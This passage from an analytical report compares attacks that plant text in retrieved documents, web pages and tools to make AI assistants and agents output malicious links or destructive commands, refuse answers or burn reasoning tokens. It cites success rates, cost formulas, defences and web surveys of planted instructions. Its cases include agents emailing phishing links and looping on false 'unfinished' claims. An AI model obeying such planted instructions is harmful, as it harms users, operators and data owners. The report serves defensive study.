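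They also argue that newer models are more vulnerable. Under attack, Claude Fable 5 used 3,900 reasoning tokens, compared with 1,710 for Claude 3.7, and GPT-5 used 3,610, compared with 2,180 for o3-mini. These are total counts under attack, not increases over normal use, so part of the difference could be that newer models reason more about everything. The OpenAI comparison also depends on the dataset and on which older model is used. The OpenAI figures above match the FreshQA results, but on SQuAD GPT-5 used fewer tokens under attack than o3-mini, and the older o1 used more than either model on both datasets. The evidence shows newer models are still vulnerable, but it doesn't establish a steady trend toward greater vulnerability.

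### What the extra tokens cost

Kumar and colleagues give $270 per million output tokens as the price of GPT-5.5 Pro, one of the most expensive reasoning models. At that price, a hypothetical attack that raised every answer from 1,000 to 13,000 reasoning tokens would raise the reasoning cost per answer from $0.27 to $3.51. For 10,000 questions, the total would rise from $2,700 to $35,100.

Most companies would lose much less. At the $10 per million that Kumar and colleagues give for GPT-5, the same attack would raise the bill from $100 to $1,300. It is also unlikely that every question would retrieve the planted text. If a share *s* of questions retrieve it and each of those costs *m* times as much as usual, the whole bill grows by a factor of

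$$1 + s(m-1)$$

With *m* = 13 and *s* = 1%, the factor is 1.12, so the $2,700 bill becomes $3,024. To do serious financial damage, an attacker needs passages that the system retrieves for many different questions. The POISONCRAFT results suggest this is difficult when users' questions are varied.

### Slowdowns through a poisoned corpus

Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *CODE*, included the search in their tests. They planted one passage for each of 200 numerical questions from HotpotQA and 200 from MuSiQue, both collections of questions that need several facts. The retriever, Contriever, returned the planted passage every time. The last column below shows the result with the most effective of four defences for each model.

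| Model | Normal tokens, HotpotQA | Under attack | Increase | Increase with best defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 383 | 7,996 | 20.8× | 5.3× |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1,549 | 10,721 | 6.9× | 4.0× |
| Qwen-Plus | 2,252 | 55,665 | 24.7× | 2.9× |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 941 | 9,795 | 10.4× | 5.4× |
| GPT-5.1 | 447 | 3,376 | 7.6× | 2.1× |

The increases on MuSiQue were a little smaller, ranging from 5.3 to 21.6 times. Accuracy rose for every model on both datasets. GPT-5.1, for example, went from 72% to 81% on HotpotQA. This is probably because the planted passages included the correct number. The attacker therefore had to know the answer, which is easy for a public fact but much harder for a question about a company's private records. The attacker also knew each question in advance and could see how many tokens the target model used, which a chatbot's users normally can't.

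### Agents that keep working

Agents usually decide for themselves when a task is finished, so planted text can also raise costs by persuading an agent to continue. Each call to the model typically includes the results of earlier steps, which makes long tasks disproportionately expensive. If the first prompt has *P* tokens and every step adds *T* more, *N* calls process

$$NP + \frac{N(N-1)}{2}\,T$$

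input tokens in total, as Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) set out in *Persistent Billable State*. With *P* = 1,000 and *T* = 500, five calls process 10,000 tokens and fifty process 662,500. Ten times as many calls use about 66 times as much input, although discounts for recently processed text reduce the bill.

In *LoopTrap*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested content in web pages and documents that makes an agent think a finished task is unfinished. Across eight agents and 60 tasks, fixed texts multiplied the number of steps by 2.33 on average. Texts adapted to each agent multiplied it by 3.57 on average and by 25 at most. Mathematics tasks were more resistant than open-ended research, probably because an agent can check whether a calculation is complete. The researchers simulated the tools' replies, so the increases might differ with real websites.

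In *OTora* (Li, Mu and colleagues, 2026), planted text first leads an agent to the attacker's page, and content on that page then slows the agent down. Under this attack, a shopping agent built on Llama-3.1-70B took 325 seconds instead of 30 and used 9.7 times as many reasoning tokens, but chose the right products about as often as it did without the attack. The attacker had access to that model's internals. When the attacker had only outside access to GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Flash, text planted in content the shopping agent read led it to the attacker's page at most 58% of the time.

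The largest relative increases in output come from attackers who control a tool, which takes more access than planting a passage. In a simulator, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Max Tokens*, replaced a tool's server with a malicious version that made agents call it repeatedly and at length. The largest increase was 658-fold, when Mistral Large's average output rose from 87 tokens to 57,255. The six models still completed most tasks. Other jobs on the same hardware ran at roughly half their normal speed, so people who never used the poisoned tool would have been affected too.

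*OverServe* (Yu, Mamo and colleagues, 2026) studied a customer who supplies both a tool and a request to the provider's agent. In all three repetitions of one task, the agent made 200 calls instead of five and stopped only because it reached its limit. It had completed the original job. The tool always reported truthfully that the service had not finished, so a check for false statements would have found nothing. Because the customer pays a flat fee, the provider bears the cost of the extra calls.

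Zhang, Xia and colleagues tested an attack in which the attacker controls the results from a document service that the agent already uses. Of 69 attacked sessions with a known price, 51 cost more than $0.10 and the most expensive cost $3.40. The most expensive of nine normal sessions cost $0.025, though these involved a different task. In four-turn sessions, the attacks raised the cost by at most 31%, so most of the expense in the longer sessions probably came from making the agent work for more turns.

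### Filters and requests to be brief

Three guardrail products that look for malicious prompts, Lakera, GA Guard and Llama Guard, flagged none of the OverThink text. Kumar and colleagues also tested a filter that used GPT-4o to remove irrelevant material before the text reached the reasoning model. When the attacker had tailored the planted text to its surroundings, the filter reduced reasoning on MuSR puzzles to slightly below its normal level, but accuracy was 30%, compared with 60% without an attack. With generic planted text, the model still used six times its normal number of tokens and got every question wrong. The filter had apparently kept the planted problem and removed the evidence.

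Rewording the retrieved text worked better. The amount of reasoning fell to half the normal level for generic text and 1.5 times normal for tailored text, with accuracy of 50% and 40% respectively. Kumar and colleagues call the defences they tried largely ineffective, which seems too strong because rewording removed most of the extra reasoning. But if rewording harms accuracy as much on clean documents, a company would lose many correct answers to prevent a rare attack.

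An operator can also ask the model to be brief. Zhang, Jia and colleagues tried three such instructions, along with a filter for untrustworthy passages. Stating a token budget in the prompt reduced GPT-5.1's increase from 7.6 times to 2.1 times, but reduced DeepSeek-R1's only from 20.8 times to 14.6 times. The model may ignore this budget because nothing enforces it.

Some models have a setting for reasoning effort. Under the OverThink attack, o1 used 10,180 reasoning tokens on high effort and about half as many (4,940) on low. The low figure was still 14 times what o1 normally uses at that setting.

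### Token, time and cost limits

A hard limit on output length makes the worst-case cost predictable. If the software stops every answer at 4,000 output tokens, the output for each answer can cost at most $1.08, even at $270 per million tokens. But a reasoning model writes its answer last, so a limit that cuts off the reasoning may leave no answer at all. Kumar and colleagues warn that users may then pay for incomplete or empty responses. In that case, the attacker has in effect blocked the answer, and the operator has still paid for 4,000 tokens.

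It is hard to choose a reasoning-token limit that separates attacks from ordinary work. In the CODE tests, Qwen-Plus averaged 3,270 reasoning tokens on MuSiQue without an attack, while GPT-5.1 averaged 3,376 on HotpotQA under attack. The operator has to set the limit for each model and type of question, and revise it whenever the model changes.

Zhang, Xia and colleagues measured how often limits interrupt legitimate work. A cap on consecutive tool calls stopped all 60 of their normal workflows of 8 to 12 steps. In another test, a fixed spending limit of $0.10 stopped 9 of 24 tasks, each after the agent had completed nine of its ten milestones, so the operator paid for nearly all of the work and got no result.

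When the researchers let the agent spend up to $0.16 once software had confirmed progress, it completed 22 of 24 tasks instead of 13. They acknowledge that the larger budget alone might explain the improvement. Confirming progress independently is still sensible, because an agent misled by planted text may wrongly report that it needs more time.

Zhou and colleagues found that caps on tokens and tool calls reduced the maximum cost, but the attack still succeeded for most models and used as much of the remaining allowance as possible. If a limit covers a whole company's monthly spending, an attacker who exhausts it cuts off every user.

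Time limits protect users from long waits and free up hardware. A one-minute limit would have stopped the 325-second shopping session, but the user would have lost the purchase. Some services seem to set very long limits. In *ReasoningBomb* (2026), the web version of DeepSeek-R1 reasoned for 654 seconds about a single prompt, although that prompt came from a user rather than a retrieved passage. Time is also a noisier measure than token count, because a busy server can make a normal answer slow.

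Alerts don't have to interrupt anything, so the operator can set them lower than hard limits. An alert could compare the cost of each answer with the cost of the same model's earlier answers to similar questions. This would usually catch a thirteenfold increase but not a slow attack that adds 30%. *OTora* warns that gradual attacks can get past monitoring and budgets.

Zhang, Xia and colleagues tested a related alert that triggers when the prompt grows unusually fast from one step to the next. It gave false alarms in 2 of 1,050 normal runs and was the first of their controls to trigger in 40 of 41 recorded attacks. They also constructed attacks that made the prompt grow slowly enough to avoid the alert, but other limits stopped these before any cost more than about $0.105. The false-alarm rate might be higher in a company where agents often open long documents for good reasons.

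Such an alert also identifies the cause of the jump, which is the text the agent has just retrieved. The software can shorten that text and let the agent continue instead of ending the task. In tasks that depended on earlier results, agents completed 10 of 12 with one provider and 11 of 12 with another when the software replaced old results with short summaries, but only 2 of 12 with each when it deleted them.

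## Which goal is easiest to achieve, and which does the most harm?

Ranking the goals by success rates from separate studies would be misleading, because the studies used different models, corpora and questions. UniC-RAG allows a fairer comparison, because Geng and colleagues tested malicious links, harmful commands and denial of service in the same setup. They did not test slowdown attacks.

### Three goals in one experiment

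Geng and colleagues picked 500 HotpotQA questions at random and planted 100 passages in a corpus of about 5.6 million. For each question, the Contriever retriever fetched 5, 10 or 20 passages and Llama-3-8B wrote the reply. The researchers sorted the questions by meaning into equal-sized groups of about five and tuned one planted passage to each group. For each goal, all 100 planted passages carried the same instruction to the model.

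| What the attacker wanted | Retrieved (5 fetched) | Success (5 fetched) | Success once retrieved | Success (20 fetched) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Link for more information | 99.6% | 90.8% | 91% | 92.2% |
| Link to update the model | 99.8% | 98.4% | 99% | 99.4% |
| Link to log in to a bank | 100% | 80.8% | 81% | 82.8% |
| Link to invest money | 99.8% | 81.0% | 81% | 85.6% |
| Command to delete all files | 87.6% | 45.6% | 52% | 63.0% |
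| Command to overwrite a disk | 88.0% | 54.2% | 62% | 72.0% |
| Command to delete database contents | 89.8% | 56.8% | 63% | 70.0% |
| Command to download malware | 88.0% | 50.8% | 58% | 68.0% |
| Command to install a package | 88.2% | 55.0% | 62% | 73.0% |
| Refusal: not enough information | 99.6% | 85.0% | 85% | 93.6% |
| Refusal: answer might be harmful | 99.6% | 85.6% | 86% | 97.6% |
| Refusal: answer might be false | 99.4% | 85.6% | 86% | 98.2% |

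Attack success rates ranged from 80.8% to 99.4% for links, from 85.0% to 98.2% for refusals and from 45.6% to 73.0% for commands, which were the hardest goal to achieve. Links and refusals were about equally easy. On average, links succeeded slightly more often when the system fetched five passages (88% versus 85%), and refusals succeeded more often when it fetched twenty (96% versus 90%). The pretext for a link made a much bigger difference with five passages, where the update link's success rate was almost 18 percentage points higher than the bank link's.

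All these rates are probably higher than a real attacker would get. The test attacker knew the 500 questions and had a copy of the retriever, although not of the corpus. HotpotQA was also the easiest to attack of Geng and colleagues' four corpora. When the retriever fetched five passages, the "more information" link succeeded for 82.2% of questions on Natural Questions, 73.2% on MS MARCO and 68.2% on a copy of Wikipedia split into 47.8 million passages. They compared the goals only on HotpotQA with Llama-3-8B, so the order might differ with other corpora or models.

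### Where the commands fell behind

Dividing success by retrieval shows how often the model met the attacker's goal once it had received a planted passage. With five passages fetched, the first goal of each kind in the table gives

$$\frac{90.8}{99.6} \approx 0.91 \ \text{(link)}, \qquad \frac{45.6}{87.6} \approx 0.52 \ \text{(command)}, \qquad \frac{85.0}{99.6} \approx 0.85 \ \text{(refusal)}$$

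The command did worse than the link in retrieval, but most of the gap in success rates arose after retrieval. If the retriever had returned the command passages as often as the link passages, the command would have succeeded for about 52% of questions instead of 45.6%. Retrieval therefore accounts for only about 6 of the 45 percentage points between the two success rates.

Geng and colleagues do not explain the difference, so any explanation is conjecture. The text of the commands may cause the retrieval loss. HotpotQA asks about subjects in Wikipedia, and a line of computer code may move a passage's vector away from the vectors of such questions. The retriever returned all five kinds of command passage at nearly the same rate, which suggests a shared cause.

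The results only weakly support safety training as the explanation for the loss after retrieval. Developers train models to avoid helping with destructive acts, so one would expect deleting all files to do worst, and it did. But overwriting a disk did as well as installing a package, which is a routine task. If the model had been judging danger, installing a package should have done much better than overwriting a disk.

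Relevance may matter more than safety training. An offer of further information or a refusal can fit almost any question, but a system command makes no sense as a reply to a question about a film director. The experiment tested every goal on the same general-knowledge questions, so it can't separate the effects of relevance and safety training.

### What counted as a success

For links and commands, software searched each reply for the exact text the attacker wanted. Nobody clicked a link and no machine ran a command. Geng and colleagues call the command goal "harmful command execution", but the test checks only whether the reply contains the command. Writing the command is the first of the four events between a retrieved passage and the damage.

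An exact search would also wrongly record a success if the model quoted the command to warn the user about it, and a failure if the model changed one character but the command still worked.

For refusals, a judge model checked whether the reply answered the question. This standard was stricter in one way, because a refusal has to replace a correct answer, whereas a link can appear beside one. It was also looser, because any wording of a refusal counted.

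The refusal rates may also include questions that the system would have left unanswered without the attack, since Geng and colleagues apparently did not remove these first. Such questions probably made up a smaller share than the roughly 70% in Li and colleagues' HotpotQA tests, because the prompt in UniC-RAG didn't tell the model to decline questions it couldn't answer. But even a modest share would make refusals look easier to cause than they are.

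### Phantom: five goals and one trigger word

In *Phantom*, Chaudhari, Severi and colleagues (2024) planted a single document designed so that the retriever would return it only when a question contains a chosen name, such as Netflix or LeBron James. Their main tests used MS MARCO, which has more than 8 million passages, with 25 questions per name and three runs per test. They also recorded whether the attacker had to add text tuned to a particular model, which is a useful second measure of difficulty.

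| Goal | Models tested | Success | Text tuned to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse to answer | 4 | 67–100% | Not needed |
| Attack the named brand or person | 4 | 80–96% | Needed for two models |
| Email the retrieved text to the attacker | 1 | 55% | Raised success to 64% |
| Insult the user | 1 | 52% | Needed (0% without it) |
| Threaten the user | 1 | 28% | Needed (0% without it) |

By the second measure refusal was the easiest goal, since a plain instruction was enough for all four models. Chaudhari and colleagues suggest that it fits the existing tendency of RAG systems to hold back when they are uncertain. That is plausible, but the same tendency also inflates the success rate. Gemma-7B refused 66.7% of questions about Spotify during the attack and 57.3% without it. If *a* is the refusal rate under attack and *b* the rate without it, the share of answerable questions that the attack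 blocked is

$$\frac{a-b}{1-b}$$

provided that the system still refuses everything it refused before. For Gemma-7B and Spotify, this is only 22%. For Llama-3-8B and questions about Netflix, where refusals rose from 12.0% to 93.3%, it is 92%.

The refusal counts include ordinary refusals that the attack didn't cause. Gemma-2B refused 93.3% of questions about the iPhone, but the retriever returned the planted document for only 90.7% of them, so it refused some questions without seeing that document. The biased-opinion rates don't need a similar correction, because no model produced such an opinion without an attack. After correcting for ordinary refusals, attacks no longer clearly succeed more often at causing refusals than at producing biased opinions.

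The email test resembles UniC-RAG's command tests and gave similar results. Llama-3-8B used the email function correctly in 55% of cases without tuned text, while UniC-RAG's rate for commands, once retrieved, was 52% to 63%. The similarity may be partly chance, because Chaudhari and colleagues tested only one trigger name and counted correct requests to the email software rather than delivered messages.

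On larger models, they tested only the refusal goal. They achieved it for 51% to 68% of questions on GPT-3.5 Turbo and for 11% to 25% on GPT-4. They attribute GPT-4's lower rate to its stronger safety controls, whereas Shafran and colleagues argue that safety training makes models easier to jam. We can't tell from this comparison which view is right, because the two models also differ in general ability.

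### Wrong answers and refusals

*Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the RAG Security Bench, which runs 13 attacks under the same conditions. It divides them into denial-of-service attacks, attacks that use a trigger word to cause refusals, and targeted attacks, which aim for a particular wrong answer. The benchmark doesn't cover malicious links or harmful commands, but it compares refusal with targeted wrong answers, the goal that most research has studied.

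Two of its attacks are useful to compare because both plant an explicit instruction and differ mainly in whether that instruction is to answer wrongly or to refuse. The rates below are for GPT-4o-mini with five passages retrieved.

| Questions | Wrong answer | Refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 94% | 85% |
| HotpotQA | 99% | 100% |
| MS MARCO | 90% | 68% |
| BoolQ (yes or no) | 94% | 80% |
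| SQuAD | 100% | 100% |

Causing a refusal was no easier than causing a wrong answer here, and it was harder on three of the five datasets. Part of the gap comes from retrieval. On MS MARCO, where the gap was widest, the refusal texts scored 0.62 for retrieval and the wrong-answer texts scored 0.84, on a scale where 1 means the planted texts filled the results.

The two attacks were also tested on different questions. Zhang and colleagues had to exclude questions to which the clean system already gave the attacker's reply, which for denial of service was "I don't know". On Natural Questions, the clean system correctly answered 99% of the remaining questions for the denial-of-service attack, but only 82% of those for the wrong-answer attack. The denial-of-service attack therefore had to suppress answers that the system was very likely to get right, which may have made it look harder than it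 is.

Which goal was easier to achieve also depended on the model. On the same dataset, Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave the wrong answer for 65% of questions and refused 69%, while Llama 4 Scout gave the wrong answer for 83% and refused 57%.

When Zhang and colleagues added five correct passages per question to the Natural Questions corpus, the success rate of the refusal attack fell from 85% to 3%, and that of the wrong-answer attack fell from 94% to 16%. Each added passage began with the question itself, so the retriever ranked it very highly, and most of the planted texts dropped out of the results. These figures are therefore weak evidence about which goal is more persuasive.

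The way a retriever compares vectors can matter even more than the choice of goal. The benchmark normally ranks passages by cosine similarity, and Phantom's refusal attack then scored 0% on all five standard datasets. When Zhang and colleagues switched to the dot product $u \cdot v$, which omits the division by the vectors' lengths, the attack succeeded for 97% of questions on each of the three datasets they retested. Geng and colleagues also used the dot product for UniC-RAG.

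### Are harmful actions harder for agents too?

The low command rates in UniC-RAG come from a question-answering system with no tools. Agents routinely write commands and tool calls, so a harmful one stands out less. *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026) sorted its agent tests by whether the harm appeared in a structured argument, such as a value the agent passes to a tool, or in free text. Without a defence, attacks succeeded in 15.5% of the structured-argument tests and 19.2% of the free-text tests, averaged over five models. The 95% range for the difference ran from 11.9 points higher for free text to 4.3 points higher for structured arguments, so there was no clear difference between them.

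Chang and colleagues' phishing-email test, in which GPT-4o nearly always complied, also shows that an action isn't always a hard goal.

Better evidence on newer models would need separate results for each goal. *PIArena* (Geng, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tested phishing links, advertising, false claims that the user has lost access and fake system failures in equal numbers, but its comparison of models combines all four. It also put the planted text straight into the prompt, so it did not test retrieval. GPT-4o carried out 92% of the planted tasks. Even if every failure had involved the same goal, that goal would still have succeeded 68% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried out only 31%, so its success rates could differ widely between goals.

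### One success or many

A success rate per question doesn't mean the same thing for every goal. An attacker who wants to delete a company's files needs only one success. If each retrieval has a chance *p* of causing the damage and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* retrievals is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

With *p* at 1% and 100 retrievals, the chance of at least one success is 63%. A command that fails 99 times in 100 can therefore still be a serious threat to an agent that many people use.

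Jamming usually has to work repeatedly. In the invented company, the manager who wants to know about complaints against the travel agency might ask three different questions. If the planted ticket had an 85% chance of blocking each one, the manager would still get at least one answer 39% of the time.

Real attempts are rarely independent, because an instruction that fails once on a model will often fail again. Both 63% and 39% are therefore probably too high, but the contrast between the goals remains. Malicious links are more like harmful commands than denial of service, because a thief can profit from one stolen password, although each further victim adds to the harm.

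### Comparing the harm

| Goal | Who is hurt | What must still happen | Can the victim undo it? | Does the victim notice? | People reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious link | The user, and sometimes the user's employer | The user opens the link and gives up a password or money, or installs something | Passwords can change; lost money may be gone | Often only after the loss | Everyone who sees the link |
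| Harmful command | The owner of the machine, and people whose data is on it | The agent issues the call, the software permits it and it takes effect | Backups can restore files; nothing recalls leaked data | Deletion soon, theft perhaps never | Everyone who depends on the machine or its data |
| Refusal or soft failure | The person who needed the answer, and anyone affected by the decision | The person fails to find the answer elsewhere in time | The service recovers; a decision may be final | A refusal is visible but its cause is not; a soft failure is easy to miss | Everyone who asks about the subject |
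| Slowdown | The operator who pays, and users who wait | The passage reaches enough questions, or the limits are too loose | The service recovers; the money is spent | The operator can see it in usage records | Mainly the operator, plus users of the same hardware |

Harmful commands can do the most damage. A single command can destroy data or steal it, and the people harmed may never have used the agent. The damage can also spread to other machines, as it did in the Cline incident. But a poisoned document containing the same command does no such harm when the system reading it is a chatbot that can only write replies.

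Malicious links require less from the system, because almost any assistant can display one, but they depend on users following them. Most users who see a bad link will probably lose nothing. However, an attacker can reach many users, and victims of planted telephone numbers have already reported losing money. For assistants without tools, links seem the most serious of the four goals.

The goals can also combine. When GPT-4o emailed a phishing link to all of a user's contacts, one harmful tool call became a malicious-link attack on each of them. Some might trust the message more because it came from someone they knew.

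A refusal usually wastes only a few minutes, but the losses can add up, as some invented figures show. Suppose the company's assistant answers 1,000 questions under attack, and the attacks succeed at the rates UniC-RAG reports for five retrieved passages. A malicious link would appear in 908 replies, and if one reader in a hundred lost $500, the total would be about $4,500. An attack aimed at refusals would block 850 answers, and if each cost $5 of an employee's time, the total would be $4,250. A harmful command would appear in 456 replies and cost nothing if the assistant had no tools, or perhaps $50,000 if it erased a server once. Small changes to these assumptions would reverse the order, and none of the experiments measured clicks, losses or wasted time.

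The average harm from a refusal is also a poor guide to the rare cases in which the answer matters a great deal. A nurse who can't find out whether two drugs interact may have little time to look elsewhere. Slowdown attacks have less potential for this kind of harm because the answer still arrives. However, a long delay or an exhausted budget can have the same effect as a refusal.

### Unit 42's severity grades

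*Fooling AI Agents* grades the severity of instructions planted on web pages. Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, published it in March 2026.

| Grade | What it covers | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Disruption without lasting harm | Nonsense replies, blocking scrapers, making a reply extremely long |
| Medium | Steering the AI's output where no money is involved | Favourable hiring decisions, hiding bad reviews, making an assistant refuse a page |
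| High | Direct financial gain, or delivery of scams and phishing | Promoting a phishing site, unauthorised payments |
| Critical | Attacks on infrastructure, the model itself or private data | Deleting databases, leaking data, crashing the host machine |

Unit 42 mostly grades malicious links as high severity and destructive commands as critical, which agrees with the comparison above. The grades reflect the attacker's intent because Unit 42 has limited information about which attacks succeed. This is a sensible way to sort web pages, since an analyst can tell the intent from the planted text but can't know which AI systems will read the page or what those systems can do.

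The grades work less well for denial of service. Unit 42 rates asking a model to repeat a word thousands of times as low, making it refuse a page as medium, and running a command that uses up the machine's processor as critical. A slowdown attack like OverThink fits none of these levels well. It doesn't crash anything, but it can raise the cost of an answer more than tenfold, which is significant for a busy service.

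Another problem is that refusals can get the same grade even when the losses are very different. Planted text that only makes an assistant refuse a page is graded medium, whether the refusal is a nuisance because it stops the assistant from summarising a recipe blog or could injure a patient because it stops a hospital's assistant from reporting a drug interaction.

The definitions also overlap. The travel agency's ticket makes an assistant refuse, which counts as medium, but the agency wants to keep a contract, and attacks for direct financial gain count as high. Unit 42 lists hiding bad reviews of a business under medium, although the business would presumably profit. A blogger's text that makes Claude refuse to read a page could be low or medium, depending on whether an analyst calls it protection against scrapers or a restriction on access.

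*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) also uses a broad category, placing 8,894 planted prompts under system disruption or degradation. Of these, 8,469 are requests for corrupted or meaningless output, and only 157 are attempts to run commands, such as deleting a database. The total alone could easily lead readers to overestimate the number of destructive attacks.

A company deciding what to fix first should therefore grade the planted text together with the system that might read it. It would need to know what the system can do, who relies on its answers and how quickly those people could get the same information elsewhere. On that basis, text that blocks a drug-interaction warning at a hospital would rank above text that tells a chatbot with no tools to delete a database, although Unit 42's grades rank them in the opposite order.

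## Which of these goals do attackers pursue on the open web?

In 2026, several groups searched large, publicly available samples of the web for text addressed to AI systems. Most of what they found asks for nonsense, promotes the site it appears on or tells AI crawlers to go away. Destructive commands make up about 1% of the largest collection, and none of the surveys identifies a victim. But the groups mostly searched for stock phrases on public pages, so they could not have found a poisoned email or a false statement that contains no instruction.

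### About eight pages in a million

For *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues searched about half of the October 2025 snapshot from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. Their search covered 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts (a host is roughly one website). They compiled 3,963 phrases that people use to redirect a language model and found 27,860 matches. Many of these were tutorials and articles about prompt injection, so the researchers sorted the matches into groups, inspected them by hand and kept 12,075 planted instructions. These appeared on 9,676 pages, about 8 pages in every million, and the pages belonged to 285 hosts, about one in 87,000.

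They counted every match in HTTP headers as a planted instruction without inspecting it, because such phrases have no ordinary use there. These headers are technical information that a server sends with each page and that browsers don't display.

The researchers also searched Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected servers, and found another 3,312 instructions on 1,757 hosts. These results don't measure how common planted text is, because the researchers retrieved only servers that matched the phrases they searched for. But the results do affect the breakdown by goal, since they account for 86% of the hosts in the combined collection of 15,387 instructions.

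In the Common Crawl data, the site's own operator had planted 81% of the instructions. Another 18% were in material that other people post on a platform, such as job adverts, and 2% were in comments. The typical author therefore controls the site, unlike the attacker in the invented company example, who slips a document into someone else's collection, but is still an outsider to a search assistant that reads the whole web.

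Much of the planted text is old. Of the pages with an archived copy from a year earlier, 66% already had a planted instruction in that copy. Planted text was less common on the 10,000 most popular sites than on less popular ones.

### Nonsense, protest and promotion

Requests for meaningless output make up 55% of the combined collection, and attempts to run commands make up 1% (157 instructions on 24 hosts). The most common template, with 3,504 copies, is a request for random numbers. Another 1,521 instructions, on 139 hosts, are meant to improve somebody's reputation by promoting a product, demanding a citation or a good review, or recommending a job applicant. Only 13 are meant to extract private data.

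Khodayari and colleagues classify all of those as offensive and two other large groups as defensive: 4,093 instructions that object to the use of copyrighted or personal material, and 3,096 that try to expose automated visitors. An instruction can have several labels, so the categories add up to more than the total. The offensive and defensive labels overlap heavily. System disruption appears on 1,864 of the 2,042 hosts and data protection on 1,795, so at least 1,617 hosts have both. Two-thirds of the hosts had only one planted instruction, so the researchers often gave both labels to the same text. For example, a site owner who tells scrapers to return random numbers is sabotaging the scraper to protect the site.

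There is no category for refusal or stalling, but the list of common templates gives a rough idea of how often they occur. Three of the top ten tell the model to stop with an error, reject further instructions or treat the content as off limits. Together they account for 1,965 instructions on at most 21 hosts. Another, which asks the model to repeat a fixed text endlessly, appears on 1,018 hosts, half of those in the collection. Nearly all the copies seem to be in the same unusual header, so a single product or hosting company might be responsible.

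The promotion figures also leave out many links. One template, which tells the model to send the user to a particular website, appears 1,262 times, always on the same host. The entire product-promotion category contains only 1,040 instructions, so the researchers must have put at least some of the copies elsewhere, probably among the 2,632 instructions with no clear purpose. All the copies come from one site owner with many pages, so counting instructions makes the practice look more widespread than it is.

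### Google's scan and the 32% rise

Google published its own scan of Common Crawl in April 2026. It used software to search for known phrases, used its Gemini model to check whether each piece of text was suspiciously out of place, and had people review the results. The scan found harmless pranks, helpful guidance for AI summaries, search optimisation, attempts to deter AI agents, and malicious instructions aimed at stealing data or destroying files.

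Google gave no count for any category and reported only that the malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. That could mean a rise from 25 cases to 33 or from 2,500 to 3,300. Common Crawl's monthly snapshots also vary between 2 and 3 billion pages, and Google doesn't say whether it adjusted for their size. The 32% figure is weak evidence of growth, although growth would not be surprising as more people use agents.

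Google judged the malicious cases to be unsophisticated. It thought the file-deleting instructions were unlikely to succeed, and that most came from individual site owners experimenting or joking. It found no significant number of advanced attacks, such as the data-theft prompts that researchers published in 2025. Google expects attacks to grow in scale and sophistication soon, because agents are becoming more capable and attackers can use AI to cut their costs.

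### What security companies report

Unit 42 based its March 2026 report, which also introduced the severity grades, on its own telemetry (data that its security systems collect). The most common intent was irrelevant output, at 28.6% of detections, followed by data destruction (14.2%), getting past AI content moderation (9.5%), search manipulation and restricting AI access (8.1% each), and unauthorised payments (6.2%). A chart in the report gives 5.5% for content moderation instead. The report's shares for all intents add up to 99.5% with the higher figure and 95.5% with the lower, so 9.5% is probably correct.

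Unit 42's share for destruction is about 14 times the share of command attempts in the academic study. Differing definitions explain a little of the gap. Khodayari and colleagues separately counted 263 instructions that tell a model to alter or damage itself, but including them raises their share only to 2.7%. A company that blocks malicious sites probably also encounters a different part of the web than a public archive covers. Unit 42 did not publish the number of pages behind its percentages, so 14.2% could represent a handful of sites or thousands.

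The most elaborate case in the report is a scam advertisement for "military" glasses, detected in December 2025. The page contained 24 attempts, hidden in many ways, to make an automated ad checker approve it. The attack had an obvious commercial purpose, unlike a prank.

In April 2026, Forcepoint, another security company, published *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, for which Sewani searched for four trigger phrases and picked ten live sites. Two payloads were meant to promote a site or its owner, two to obtain payments, and two to make the model refuse, while one contained a file-deleting command. The other three were meant to obtain a secret key, send an agent to an administration page, and change the model's output, respectively. Ten hand-picked examples can't show how common any goal is.

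Sewani infers from wording shared between sites that attackers are using organised tooling. The shared wording could also come from people copying jokes from each other. Khodayari and colleagues found no evidence of coordination, even though 54 templates accounted for 95% of their collection. The page's code labels one of the two refusal texts as AI humour. Sewani thinks the label is meant to fool anyone who inspects the page, but it may be accurate.

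Criminal intent is much clearer in Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, from July 2026. One campaign used fake documentation for a Python package, with hidden text instructing coding agents to buy a $3 licence, supposedly required to fix an error. The page offered card and cryptocurrency payment. The attacker had ten code repositories linked to similar sites and had pushed the fake documentation up the search results. The other campaign imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and included instructions for AI systems to rank the fake site first.

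### Instructions in headers

*Prompt injection in HTTP headers* (Andrews, 2026) examined only the HTTP headers of 217 million page responses, a tenth of Common Crawl's September 2026 snapshot. The study comes from Signals Corps, which sells security software for AI agents. It found 7,959 sites that sent a header written for AI systems. Most of them, 7,271, pointed to another resource, such as a file that explains the site to AI systems. Only 30 sites tried to give a model orders. Of these, 22 were playing pranks and a few asked for real actions.

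Khodayari and colleagues found 5,408 header instructions in Common Crawl, compared with Andrews's thirty sites, but they counted every copy of an instruction, while Andrews counted sites. Their Common Crawl data covered more than five times as many pages as Andrews's and had at most 179 hosts whose operators had planted instructions anywhere.

Signals Corps later checked llms.txt files, which website owners write for AI systems to read. Of 113,457 sites with such a file, two contained an injection attempt.

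### The findings side by side

| Survey | Links and promotion | Destructive commands | Refusal or stalling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khodayari and colleagues: 15,387 instructions | 1,521 for reputation, plus up to 1,262 sending users to one site | 157 command attempts | No category; 1,965 to stop or refuse and 1,023 to repeat endlessly among the top ten templates |
| Google: no counts | Found | Found; judged unlikely to succeed | Found, as deterrence |
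| Unit 42: sample size not given | 8.1% search manipulation | 14.2% data destruction | 8.1% access restriction; stalling not listed separately |
| Sewani: 10 chosen cases | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Zscaler: 2 campaigns | 1 fake site (the other sought payments) | None | None |
| Andrews: 30 sites with injection attempts | No separate count | A few requests for real actions | 2 sites with refusal strings |

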